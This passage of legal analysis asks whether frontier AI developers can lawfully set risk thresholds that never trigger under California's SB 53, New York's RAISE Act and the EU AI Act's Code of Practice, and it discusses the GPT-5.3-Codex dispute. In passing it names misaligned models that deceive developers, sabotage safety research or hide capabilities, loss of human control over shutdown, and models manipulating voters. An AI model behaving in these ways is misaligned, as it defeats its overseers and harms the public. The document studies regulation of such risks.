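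The disadvantage is that a company can drop a voluntary promise much more easily. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because it would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". When a company has two documents, this is true only of the commitments in the compliance framework, because SB 53's duty to publish a justification for material changes doesn't cover a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic chose to publish the new version of its voluntary policy in February 2026, with a list of previous versions.

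The Attorney General would have other ways to enforce a voluntary promise. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description fairly well. The state could argue that the document is therefore a framework, whatever the company calls it. The company would reply that the statute requires one published framework and that it has said which document that is. The company's argument is probably stronger, because the penalty provision refers to a single framework, and a court might hesitate to punish a developer for promising more than the law required.

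A claim about misleading statements looks more promising. If a company told the public it was following its voluntary policy while knowing it wasn't, it could breach SB 53's rule against false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith wouldn't protect it. But the rule wouldn't apply to a company that openly abandoned its policy.

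Even the promises in the binding document can be enforced only if someone finds out that they have been broken. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Vague promises make violations harder to detect. An employee can tell that a company kept training a model after promising to stop, but may not know whether its safeguards were "appropriate".

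## Whether a threshold that never triggers is lawful in California and New York

A large developer can probably publish a threshold that none of its models will ever reach without breaking California or New York law, as long as it is honest about what the threshold does. It would probably break the law if it presented the threshold as a working safeguard while knowing that its models could be dangerous below it. As of 4 December 2026, there were no publicly known court rulings on either point or enforcement actions over a developer's thresholds, so any view of what is lawful rests on interpreting the statutes' wording.

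### The argument that it is lawful

The argument has three premises: SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its approach, it sets no standard for that approach, and it lets the developer change its framework at any time. Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded in November 2025 that nothing in the act stops a big company from announcing in effect that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it thinks them unimportant. The group added that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

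The premise about description relies on section 22757.12(a), which requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). A clear description of a bad approach seems to satisfy that requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection went further in its September 2025 synopsis, writing that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. If "whether" is right, a developer can comply by saying that it does not do these things.

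But the word "whether" comes from the committee's analysis, while the statute uses only "how", which assumes that the developer has some approach to describe. Later in the same analysis, the committee wrote that the framework "must include" an explanation of the capability thresholds the developer will use. The premise therefore lets a developer decide where to set its thresholds, but doesn't clearly let it have none.

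The strongest of the three premises is that the law sets no standard for thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment also reads the law as not specifying which standards or methods a framework must contain. The drafters used the word "reasonable" for the schedule of reports on internal use, the internal channel for employees' concerns, and statements made in good faith, but not for thresholds. They also had an example of a stricter rule in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, and the committee described SB 53 as "much narrower" than it.

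Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy, but the update doesn't excuse what the company did before. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model has crossed a threshold that calls for extra safeguards. The developer can raise the threshold, publish the change with a justification, and then release the model without the safeguards. If it releases the model without the safeguards before raising the threshold, it has already failed to comply with its framework.

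The case is harder if the developer releases a model after raising the threshold but before publishing the change, which it has 30 days to do. Suppose it raises the threshold on 1 March, releases the model on 5 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. It met the deadline, but the statute requires it to comply with the framework it publishes, and on 5 March the published version still called for safeguards. The Attorney General would have a good argument that the developer couldn't yet rely on a change it hadn't published.

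A developer can limit how long a strict threshold applies by revising it, but that doesn't show that a threshold that never triggers was lawful when adopted.

### The argument that it is unlawful

SB 53 refers to thresholds that the developer uses "to identify and assess whether" a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A threshold that can't be used to identify any such capabilities arguably isn't the kind the provision refers to.

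Suppose a law required schools to describe the temperature they use to identify pupils with a fever. A school that chose 39.5°C would miss many sick children but find some. A school that chose 50°C would find none, because no living child is that hot, so it would be odd to say that it uses that temperature to identify fevers. A developer whose threshold never triggers is in much the same position as the second school.

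The developer could answer that the provision describes what thresholds are for but sets no standard for how well they must work. And if none of its models could materially contribute to harm above the statutory figures, even a correct threshold would never trigger. The argument from purpose therefore works only against a developer whose models could pose a catastrophic risk while staying below the threshold. After the break-ins of summer 2026, the developers of the most capable models would find it hard to claim that their models couldn't pose such a risk, at least for hacking.

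The state could make a second argument from the definition of a frontier AI framework. The framework's protocols must "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and protocols that never come into operation don't mitigate anything. The penalty provision gives this argument some support, because it applies to a developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", and a document that doesn't meet the definition is presumably not compliant.

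However, definitions usually sort things by kind rather than quality, so a weak framework can still count as a framework, although an empty document would not. Many developers also apply filters and account monitoring to every model, whatever its test results. A framework that describes those protections mitigates catastrophic risk even if its thresholds never trigger.

The duty to implement and comply with the framework gives the state limited help, because it holds a developer only to what the framework promises. If a threshold never triggers, the developer complies by running the tests it promised and need do nothing more, though it would break the law by skipping them. A company that promises a lot therefore runs a greater risk of violating the duty than one that promises almost nothing.

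The state could also point to the first of the ten topics, how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". METR found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, so having them is arguably a consensus practice. But the companies don't agree on where to set them, and a developer could describe its approach as considering a standard and rejecting it.

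Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to carry out its purposes. This rule would help the state more if safety were the act's only purpose. The legislature's findings state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but they also declare an intent "to create more transparency." A developer that openly describes a useless threshold does give the public more information. The developer would also argue that a court shouldn't penalize it for setting a threshold too high when the statute gives no indication of where the limit is.

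Based on the statutory text alone, the developer has the better argument if the dispute is over the level of a threshold, but the state does if the framework is empty. A threshold that never triggers falls between these cases, and whether it is lawful will often depend on what the developer says about it.

### Why the false-statement rule matters most

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large frontier developers from misleading anyone about how they implement or comply with their frameworks.

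A developer that publishes a threshold usually implies that models below it lack capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. That implication is misleading if the developer's own tests show that a model below the threshold could guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

The exception covers only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely believes its models are harmless because it never tested them may be acting in good faith, but its statement probably isn't reasonable. The exception also doesn't cover a plausible published explanation if staff emails show that nobody at the developer believed it.

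The reasonableness condition adds a limited test of adequacy to a statute that otherwise has none. A judge would have to look at test results, expert evidence and probably other companies' thresholds to decide whether a developer could reasonably say that models below its threshold were safe. The drafters may not have intended this, since the Assembly committee lists the exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

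A developer can avoid most of this scrutiny by choosing its words carefully. It might describe the same threshold in any of these ways:

- "Models below this threshold do not pose a catastrophic risk." The developer must believe this and have reasonable grounds for it.
- "We use this threshold to decide when a model needs major new safeguards." This is accurate, but a court might still find that the framework as a whole gives a false impression.
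- "We do not expect any model to reach this threshold, and models below it may pose catastrophic risks." If this is true, it can't be a false statement.

Few companies would want to publish the last version, because customers, insurers and the lawyers of anyone later injured would read it. Since an honest description of a useless threshold is embarrassing, the false-statement rule puts some pressure on developers to set useful ones.

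Redactions could weaken that pressure. A developer may remove material from its published framework when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the technical details of a threshold are redacted, readers might not be able to tell that no model will reach it. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full text for five years, so the Attorney General might still obtain it in a lawsuit.

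### Four invented frameworks

None of these frameworks belongs to a real company. The assessments are analysis and assume that the developer follows its written framework.

| Framework | Assessment under SB 53 | What could change the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harms below the statutory level | Safe | A claim to guard against all serious misuse |
| Starts at thousands of deaths | Contestable, probably lawful if frank | A claim to catch every catastrophic risk as the statute defines it |
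| Has a threshold no foreseeable model meets | Contestable, and likely unlawful if the developer knows of dangers below the threshold and implies there are none | Good evidence that its models can't cause harm on that scale |
| Has no thresholds | Likely unlawful | A court's acceptance that case-by-case judgement is enough |

A developer can lawfully have no threshold for a model whose worst foreseeable misuse would hurt a dozen people, because the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover that harm. But the developer must apply the definition correctly, counting serious injuries as well as deaths. It also can't assume that a model that could help with a small attack would be no help with a larger one.

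Suppose a developer's thresholds start at thousands of deaths, and its model could give expert-level help with a chemical attack on an office building that would kill or seriously injure about 300 people, but couldn't help with anything larger. The risk is catastrophic under SB 53, but the framework's thresholds don't identify the model. The developer can reply that SB 53 requires it to describe the thresholds it uses, and that it has done so. Its position would be stronger if its framework explained that it reserves thresholds for the largest harms and has specialists review each model for smaller ones, because it would then have a protocol that covers the office attack.

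A general promise could defeat this defence. OpenAI made one in its compliance document, which commits the company to managing catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. If the developer in this example had made the same promise, the Attorney General could argue that it broke that promise by doing nothing about a risk of 300 casualties, and wouldn't need to prove that the statute forbids high thresholds.

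A framework whose threshold never triggers is lawful if the developer has tested its models thoroughly and has good evidence that none could cause harm above the statutory figures. The developer should revisit the threshold as its models improve. A developer that knows some of its models could cause such harm, but implies that they couldn't, is likely breaking the false-statement rule.

The hardest case is a developer that openly admits its models may be dangerous below the threshold. On Americans for Responsible Innovation's reading, the admission keeps the developer within the law. The state would have to rely on the purpose of thresholds and the definition of a framework. The state would probably win if the document contained no other protections, since the developer would have conceded that its protocols never mitigate anything, but it would probably lose if the document described real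 safeguards that apply to every model.

**Having no thresholds.** The text fairly clearly requires a developer to have thresholds. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The word "may" makes tiers optional but suggests that thresholds themselves are required. The provision on updates refers to "any criteria that trigger updates", which allows for a developer that has none, and the drafters could have worded the threshold provision the same way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's example of a company that says it does "essentially nothing" therefore slightly overstates what the text permits.

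Yet the developer could quickly fix the defect by adding one very high threshold. It would then have a framework whose threshold never triggers, which is much harder to challenge.

### Whether New York demands more

New York requires a fuller explanation of a developer's thresholds than California does, but not better thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains the relevant wording, and the codified version in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* keeps it, effective 1 January 2027.

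| Subject | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Which demands more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish | The same verbs | Neither |
| Its contents | "Describes how" the developer "approaches" ten topics | "Describes in detail how" it "handles" the same topics | New York |
| Thresholds | "Defining and assessing thresholds" the developer uses | The same words | Neither |
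| Revision | "Review and, as appropriate, update" every year | The same words | Neither |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer requests and the state office agrees to | New York |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of "discovering" the incident | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, or of learning enough for a "reasonable belief" | New York |
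| Interpretation | Courts must construe the act liberally | No such clause | California |

A developer can have an approach to a problem without ever dealing with it. "Handles" suggests that the developer does something about the problem, so "we don't" is a less plausible answer. "In detail" rules out a few sentences of generalities. For a threshold, the detail would presumably include the capability in question, the tests for it and the reasons for setting the threshold at that level. A developer that explained all this would find it hard to hide that it expects no model to reach the threshold.

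The New York Act's history makes it harder to argue that the Act also requires an adequate threshold. When Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised SB 53 in November 2025, it preferred the RAISE Act because the version then awaiting signature required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. The amendment of March 2026 repealed that version before it took effect. A court would probably conclude that New York considered a reasonableness standard and dropped it. In California, comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 gives weaker evidence of legislators' intent, because they passed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it.

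Senator Gounardes, who introduced the amendment, has since proposed minimum standards for frameworks in New York's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), which suggests he doesn't think the Act contains any. The state office can make rules that add reporting and publication requirements. It could plausibly specify how much detail a framework needs, but a rule that set a maximum level for thresholds would be open to challenge.

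Most large developers will probably publish one framework for both states, so New York's wording may also determine how much Californians learn. California could also ask for more detail. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state makes as it begins to implement SB 53.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 depended on what the developer's own words meant. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive proof that the model reached the High level for hacking under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It treated the model as High anyway, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests and the company couldn't rule out that it had reached that level.

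*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that a High rating for hacking obliged OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and the safeguards should stop it from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

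OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In its view, the framework requires those safeguards only when a High rating for hacking occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown. OpenAI concedes in the system card that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could give the impression that the safeguards are required for internal use of any model rated High for hacking. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

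Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, its position has a weakness, because a condition that a company can't properly measure can work much like a threshold that never triggers. OpenAI states in the system card that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. It concluded from those substitutes and its staff's judgement that the model fell short on autonomy, whereas it assumed that the model had reached High for hacking because it couldn't rule that out.

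Some evidence also suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The system card reports that a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Neither point proves that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy as OpenAI understands it, but they make its absence less obvious.

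The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would help OpenAI only under the false-statement rule. OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, which is evidence of honesty. But SB 53 has no such exception for failing to comply with one's own framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's sincere belief about its meaning wouldn't settle that.

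The state would first have had to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework for SB 53. OpenAI published its current compliance document only in May 2026. If the company had published no other framework by February, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate.

Under the 30-day rule, OpenAI had to republish its framework only if the clarification changed the framework's meaning. In that case, the change was probably a material modification, and OpenAI owed the public a new version with a justification by about 7 March. OpenAI described the note as its "intended meaning" and promised to make it more explicit in future versions. If developers could narrow their commitments by clarifying them, they could easily avoid the duty to justify changes, so a court should look closely at whether readers would have understood the old wording in the same way.

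The dispute has had no public outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

### Duties that apply whatever the thresholds are

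A developer with a never-triggering threshold still has several other duties:

- **Incident reports.** It must report a critical safety incident even if the model involved was far below every threshold in its framework.
- **Transparency reports.** A large developer must still summarise its risk assessments with each new model, including the part outside evaluators played. After several reports in which every model fell far below the same threshold, readers might begin to suspect that none ever will reach it.
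- **Summaries of internal-use risk.** A large developer must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. A developer that made no assessments might claim to have nothing to send, but its framework has to describe how it assesses that risk.
- **Whistleblower protection.** California's protection for employees who report dangers depends on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, not on the company's thresholds. It therefore covers an evaluator on the staff who finds that a model below the threshold could help poison hundreds of people.
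- **Ordinary negligence law.** Neither act limits existing rights or remedies. If an attack kills 12 people, their families can still sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care, although they would have to prove that its carelessness contributed to the deaths.

The whistleblower rules are the most useful of these for exposing a threshold that never triggers, because the people who run the tests are likely to notice it first. An employee can report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the employee monthly updates on the investigation. The Assembly committee reports that a late amendment removed contractors from these protections, which matters because outside specialists do some of the testing.

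Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the New York law has no whistleblower protections of its own. Employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, which covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

A plaintiff suing for negligence could also use the threshold in a developer's published framework to show that the developer had considered a danger and decided not to act on it. The developer would reply that a criminal caused the deaths, and the amended RAISE Act expressly preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Compliance with SB 53 would help the developer but usually wouldn't be a complete defence, since courts tend to treat statutory requirements as a minimum.

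### Penalties and who can sue

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. It applies when a large developer makes a forbidden statement or fails to publish or send a compliant document, report an incident or comply with its framework. The penalty provision doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the act but faces no penalty under it.

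A million-dollar penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since only companies with more than $500 million in revenue qualify. The total penalty could be higher, because the statute doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a developer released ten models under one defective framework, the state might count ten violations, though the developer would argue for one.

Repeat violations can cost more in New York, up to $3 million each. The state office can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

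Neither act lets members of the public sue a developer for setting its thresholds too high. New York's text rules out a private right of action, and National Law Review reads SB 53 the same way. California lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

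California's Attorney General can also sue a developer under the state's Unfair Competition Law, as he did against OpenAI in November. Press accounts published by early December mention no separate claim under SB 53. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants $2,500 for each violation and a court order requiring monitoring and secure test environments. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices.

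Bonta may have chosen the Unfair Competition Law because it allows a judge to order a company to change how it operates, while SB 53's penalty provision offers only money. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. That allegation is close to a breach of SB 53's false-statement rule, but it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's thresholds were too high. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had tested the allegations when The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reported on the case.

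The federal government could make these questions moot. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a presidential order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and identifies the California and New York acts as possible prime targets. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

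## Systemic risk in the EU, a harm concept without a figure

The EU AI Act requires companies to reduce the large-scale risks of their most capable models, while California and New York mainly require them to describe how they manage such risks. But the Act doesn't set figures for casualties and property damage, as the American laws do. It defines systemic risk by the kind of model the risk comes from, the interests it threatens and how far it can spread. Without a figure, a company (a "provider" in the Act's terms) will find it harder to know where its duty begins, and also harder to satisfy that duty with a threshold that never triggers.

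### The definition, element by element

The Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the provider to the businesses that build products on its model and then to their customers.

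The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition therefore leaves out dangers that ordinary models create just as well. Even quite old models can write a convincing phishing email, so a provider can argue that such emails aren't a systemic risk. That argument doesn't apply to finding unknown flaws in banking software without human help, as long as only the most advanced models can do it.

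This comparison changes over time. Suppose only two models can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and a year later 20 cheaper ones can. The danger has grown, but on a strict reading it is no longer specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Recital 111* supports a looser reading, since it describes systemic risks as resulting from particularly high capabilities, which several models can share. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter lean towards the strict reading. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

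The Act's definition of systemic risk requires an impact on the Union market, so it leaves out harm with no effect in the EU. In practice this excludes very little, because a model on sale in Europe that could help someone poison people in Toronto could also help someone poison people in Turin. The Act uses only the word "significant", which Article 3 doesn't define, while California uses figures.

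The protected interests are much broader than life, health and property. They include fundamental rights such as privacy, free expression and protection from discrimination, and harm to these doesn't count under the American definitions. The EU list doesn't mention property, but a theft of €2 billion from European banks would still very probably qualify because of its effect on the market or on society as a whole.

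Local failures fall outside the definition because they can't spread across the value chain. A hospital that installs a model badly harms only its own patients, but if the fault is in the model and 4,000 hospitals use products built on it, all of them may make the same mistake. The requirement that harm can spread this way fits weapons less well, since nerve gas in a railway station doesn't spread through a value chain. One answer is that the model's ability to help with making weapons does spread, because every product built on the model may offer the same help.

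None of these elements includes a number of casualties, and adding one would be hard because nobody can say how many injured people a distorted election is equivalent to. The Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A 1-in-10 chance of 40 deaths means four expected deaths, a hundred times as many as a 1-in-10,000 chance of 400. A cut-off at 50 deaths would cover only the smaller risk.

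Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closest to giving a scale. The recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions a chain reaction that could affect up to a whole city, community or field of activity. But that is the top of a range, so a provider can't tell from it how small a harm can be and still count.

### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act's first amendment, in July 2026, postponed the rules for many other AI systems but left these duties on their original timetable, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

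The main difference between Article 55 and SB 53 is the duty to "mitigate" risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the California law doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial risk it finds in a model already in use. Article 55 does, although it doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

These duties bind every provider of such a model, whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. Meta, which didn't sign, has to mitigate systemic risks just as OpenAI does. X signed only the safety and security chapter, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

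*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) recognises that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its obligations under the Act.

The EU's possible fines are much larger than California's, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation. A provider that breaks the EU rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

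### What a signatory has to assess

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, every signatory must treat four risks as systemic:

- **Weapons.** The model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- **Loss of control.** People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
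- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

None of these descriptions sets a minimum number of victims. Cyber offence also includes attacks that a criminal directs from start to finish, which California's definition probably excludes.

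A signatory must also look for other systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues list many places to start, including major accidents, concentration of power, and harm to public mental health, economic security and the environment. The signatory decides which of these its model could cause on a systemic scale. Help Net Security reports that when enforcement began, the Commission named the same four risks as the Code and added threats to fundamental rights. That statement doesn't amend the Code, but a provider that had never assessed its model's effect on fundamental rights would be unwise to ignore it.

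For each risk, the signatory develops scenarios, gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate" or "critical". Like SB 53, the Code therefore doesn't require a provider to state how many deaths it expects.

### Tiers, acceptance and the decision to proceed

The signatory then compares the model with the systemic risk tiers it has defined for each risk. These tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and may also use risk estimates or the model's tendency to behave in certain ways. For example, one tier for cyber offence might be the ability to break into a small company's network without help, and a higher tier the ability to do the same to a well-defended bank.

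The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025), in a report on an expert meeting about the draft Code, suggested that tiers could classify systems by the harm they might be expected to cause. It also argued that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. The final Code permits such tiers but only requires a tier to specify a capability, so a provider can leave expected harm out of it.

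Each signatory must describe and justify how it uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also include a safety margin to allow for weak tests, safeguards that attackers bypass, and later improvements in the model. For example, a provider that considers a model unacceptable once it can complete 20 steps of a simulated attack might act at 15.

The signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds all the systemic risks acceptable, both individually and together. Otherwise, before going ahead, it must take appropriate steps, such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again.

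Before release, a signatory to the Code must also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer be. Signatories publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. California relies more on public disclosure than the Code does.

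### Whether a tier can be out of reach

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a signatory's tiers to include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". When a model reaches the top tier, the provider therefore has to define a higher one. The rule is probably meant to ensure that the provider always has another level to watch for.

A tier that no foreseeable model will reach satisfies this rule, but a provider with only such tiers would find the other rules much harder to satisfy.

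| What the Code requires | Could a provider with only unreachable tiers comply? |
|---|---|
| At least one tier the model hasn't reached | Yes |
| Tiers based on capabilities and measurable | Yes, if a test for them exists |
| "Appropriate" tiers | Probably not, if its models pose serious risks below them |
| Estimates of when a model will go beyond the highest tier already reached | Yes, but it would have to defend a date far in the future |
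| A justification that its tiers and other criteria keep every systemic risk acceptable | Only if other criteria and safeguards deal with the risks below the tiers |
| Going ahead only when the risks are acceptable | Yes, if they really are acceptable |

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which is a stronger requirement than the word suggests. For example, a tier that begins with inventing an entirely new class of weapon is no use for assessing the danger from a model that can already help a novice make a nerve agent. SB 53 does not apply "appropriate" or an equivalent term to its thresholds.

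The timeline estimates make an unreachable tier easier to spot. A provider might expect its models to improve quickly but predict that none will reach its lowest cyber tier before 2045. It would have to give its assumptions to the AI Office, whose staff could ask why the tier is so far from anything the provider is building.

A provider could still defend unreachable tiers if it applied strong safeguards to every model and showed that these kept the risk acceptable. The tiers would then have very little effect, but the public would have the protection the Code is meant to secure, so the AI Office would have a much weaker reason to intervene than against a provider with no such safeguards.

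OpenAI's compliance document, which doubles as its public summary for the Code, may lack tiers that the Code requires. Its highest tier for hacking closely matches "Critical", the level at which OpenAI has rated both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. If these models are in the highest tier, OpenAI needs a fourth tier that they haven't reached. The document also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires tiers for all four specified risks. The AI Office is entitled to the full framework, which may contain tiers that the summary leaves out.

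### The three cases under EU law

Ignoring harms below 50 casualties is safe under SB 53 but risky in the EU. Suppose a model gives novices enough help to make a poison that kills about ten people at a time. In California, each attack would fall below the statutory figure. In the EU, the provider has to consider that there might be many such attacks, because anyone with access to the model could get the same help. A signatory must assess weapons risks anyway, and significantly lowering the barriers to an attack counts regardless of the number of deaths.

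But a small harm isn't systemic just because a model was involved. If a model gives one unusual user a dangerous answer that nobody could obtain again, the provider can reasonably treat this as an isolated failure, though it may still have to report any resulting injury.

A signatory may have a tier for attacks that could kill thousands of people, but if its model could help kill 300 people in an office building, it must also estimate that risk and justify accepting it. The justification might succeed if the signatory's safeguards made the attack extremely unlikely, because the Act's definition of risk includes probability. Saying that it only acts on larger harms would not be a justification, because that doesn't address whether this risk is acceptable. Describing the policy frankly wouldn't help much either, though it might be enough in California.

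A signatory probably breaks the law if it sets risk tiers that its models never reach, knows of serious risks below those tiers, and does nothing else about them. It would have failed to set appropriate tiers, and if it released the model, it would also have done so without a sound reason for finding the risks acceptable. The same tiers might be lawful for a signatory whose models are too weak to pose serious risk.

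A provider that hasn't signed the Code doesn't need tiers. The Commission would have to judge directly whether the provider had adequately assessed and mitigated its risks under Article 55. The provider would have more freedom over its method, but would still find it difficult to defend a threshold that leads to no mitigation of a known danger. The Commission would probably still compare the provider's approach with the Code.

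### An election campaign run by a model

Suppose a political consultancy uses a model to hold private conversations with three million voters in the month before a national election. The model works out from each person's replies which false claim is most likely to keep them from voting, and turnout falls sharply in the districts it targets. The campaign injures nobody and damages no property, so it can't count as a catastrophic risk under California or New York law, however many voters it reaches.

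A consultancy's use of an AI model to run a manipulation campaign may well be a systemic risk in the EU. It harms democratic processes and fundamental rights, and other consultancies could do the same through any product built on the model. The provider's best argument would be that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because a much older model could have run the same campaign. The provider could test this by comparing how many people each model persuades in a controlled trial. However, a signatory to the EU's code of practice can't use this argument to avoid assessing the risk, because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic.

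The people targeted don't always have to be numerous. The Code's description includes targeting "high-stakes decision-makers", so a model that could reliably deceive a handful of finance ministers might pose a systemic risk.

A provider would find it hard to choose a tier for this harm. It could measure how many undecided voters change their minds after talking to the model, and compare that with a professional campaigner's results. But no experiment can establish how many changed votes are too many. A figure of 50 casualties wouldn't help either, because the harm isn't death or injury.

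Labelling alone would probably not make the risk acceptable. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI. But Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Soares that AI has significant persuasive power even when users know they are talking to a chatbot.

### Whether the missing figure matters

The main objection to the EU approach is that nobody can tell in advance where the limit is. A provider can't work out from the words "significant", "appropriate" and "acceptable" whether a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of 30 deaths is too high, yet a wrong guess could cost it 3% of its turnover. The AI Office has a similar problem, because to fine a provider it would have to persuade a court that a risk was unacceptable without a number to cite. Two providers with the same model and test results might also reach opposite conclusions, each with a plausible justification.

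Defenders can answer that the Code provides much of the missing detail. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) credits it with turning the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Other European law also works without a figure. Manufacturers must sell safe products, for example, but no statute sets the number of injuries that makes a product unsafe.

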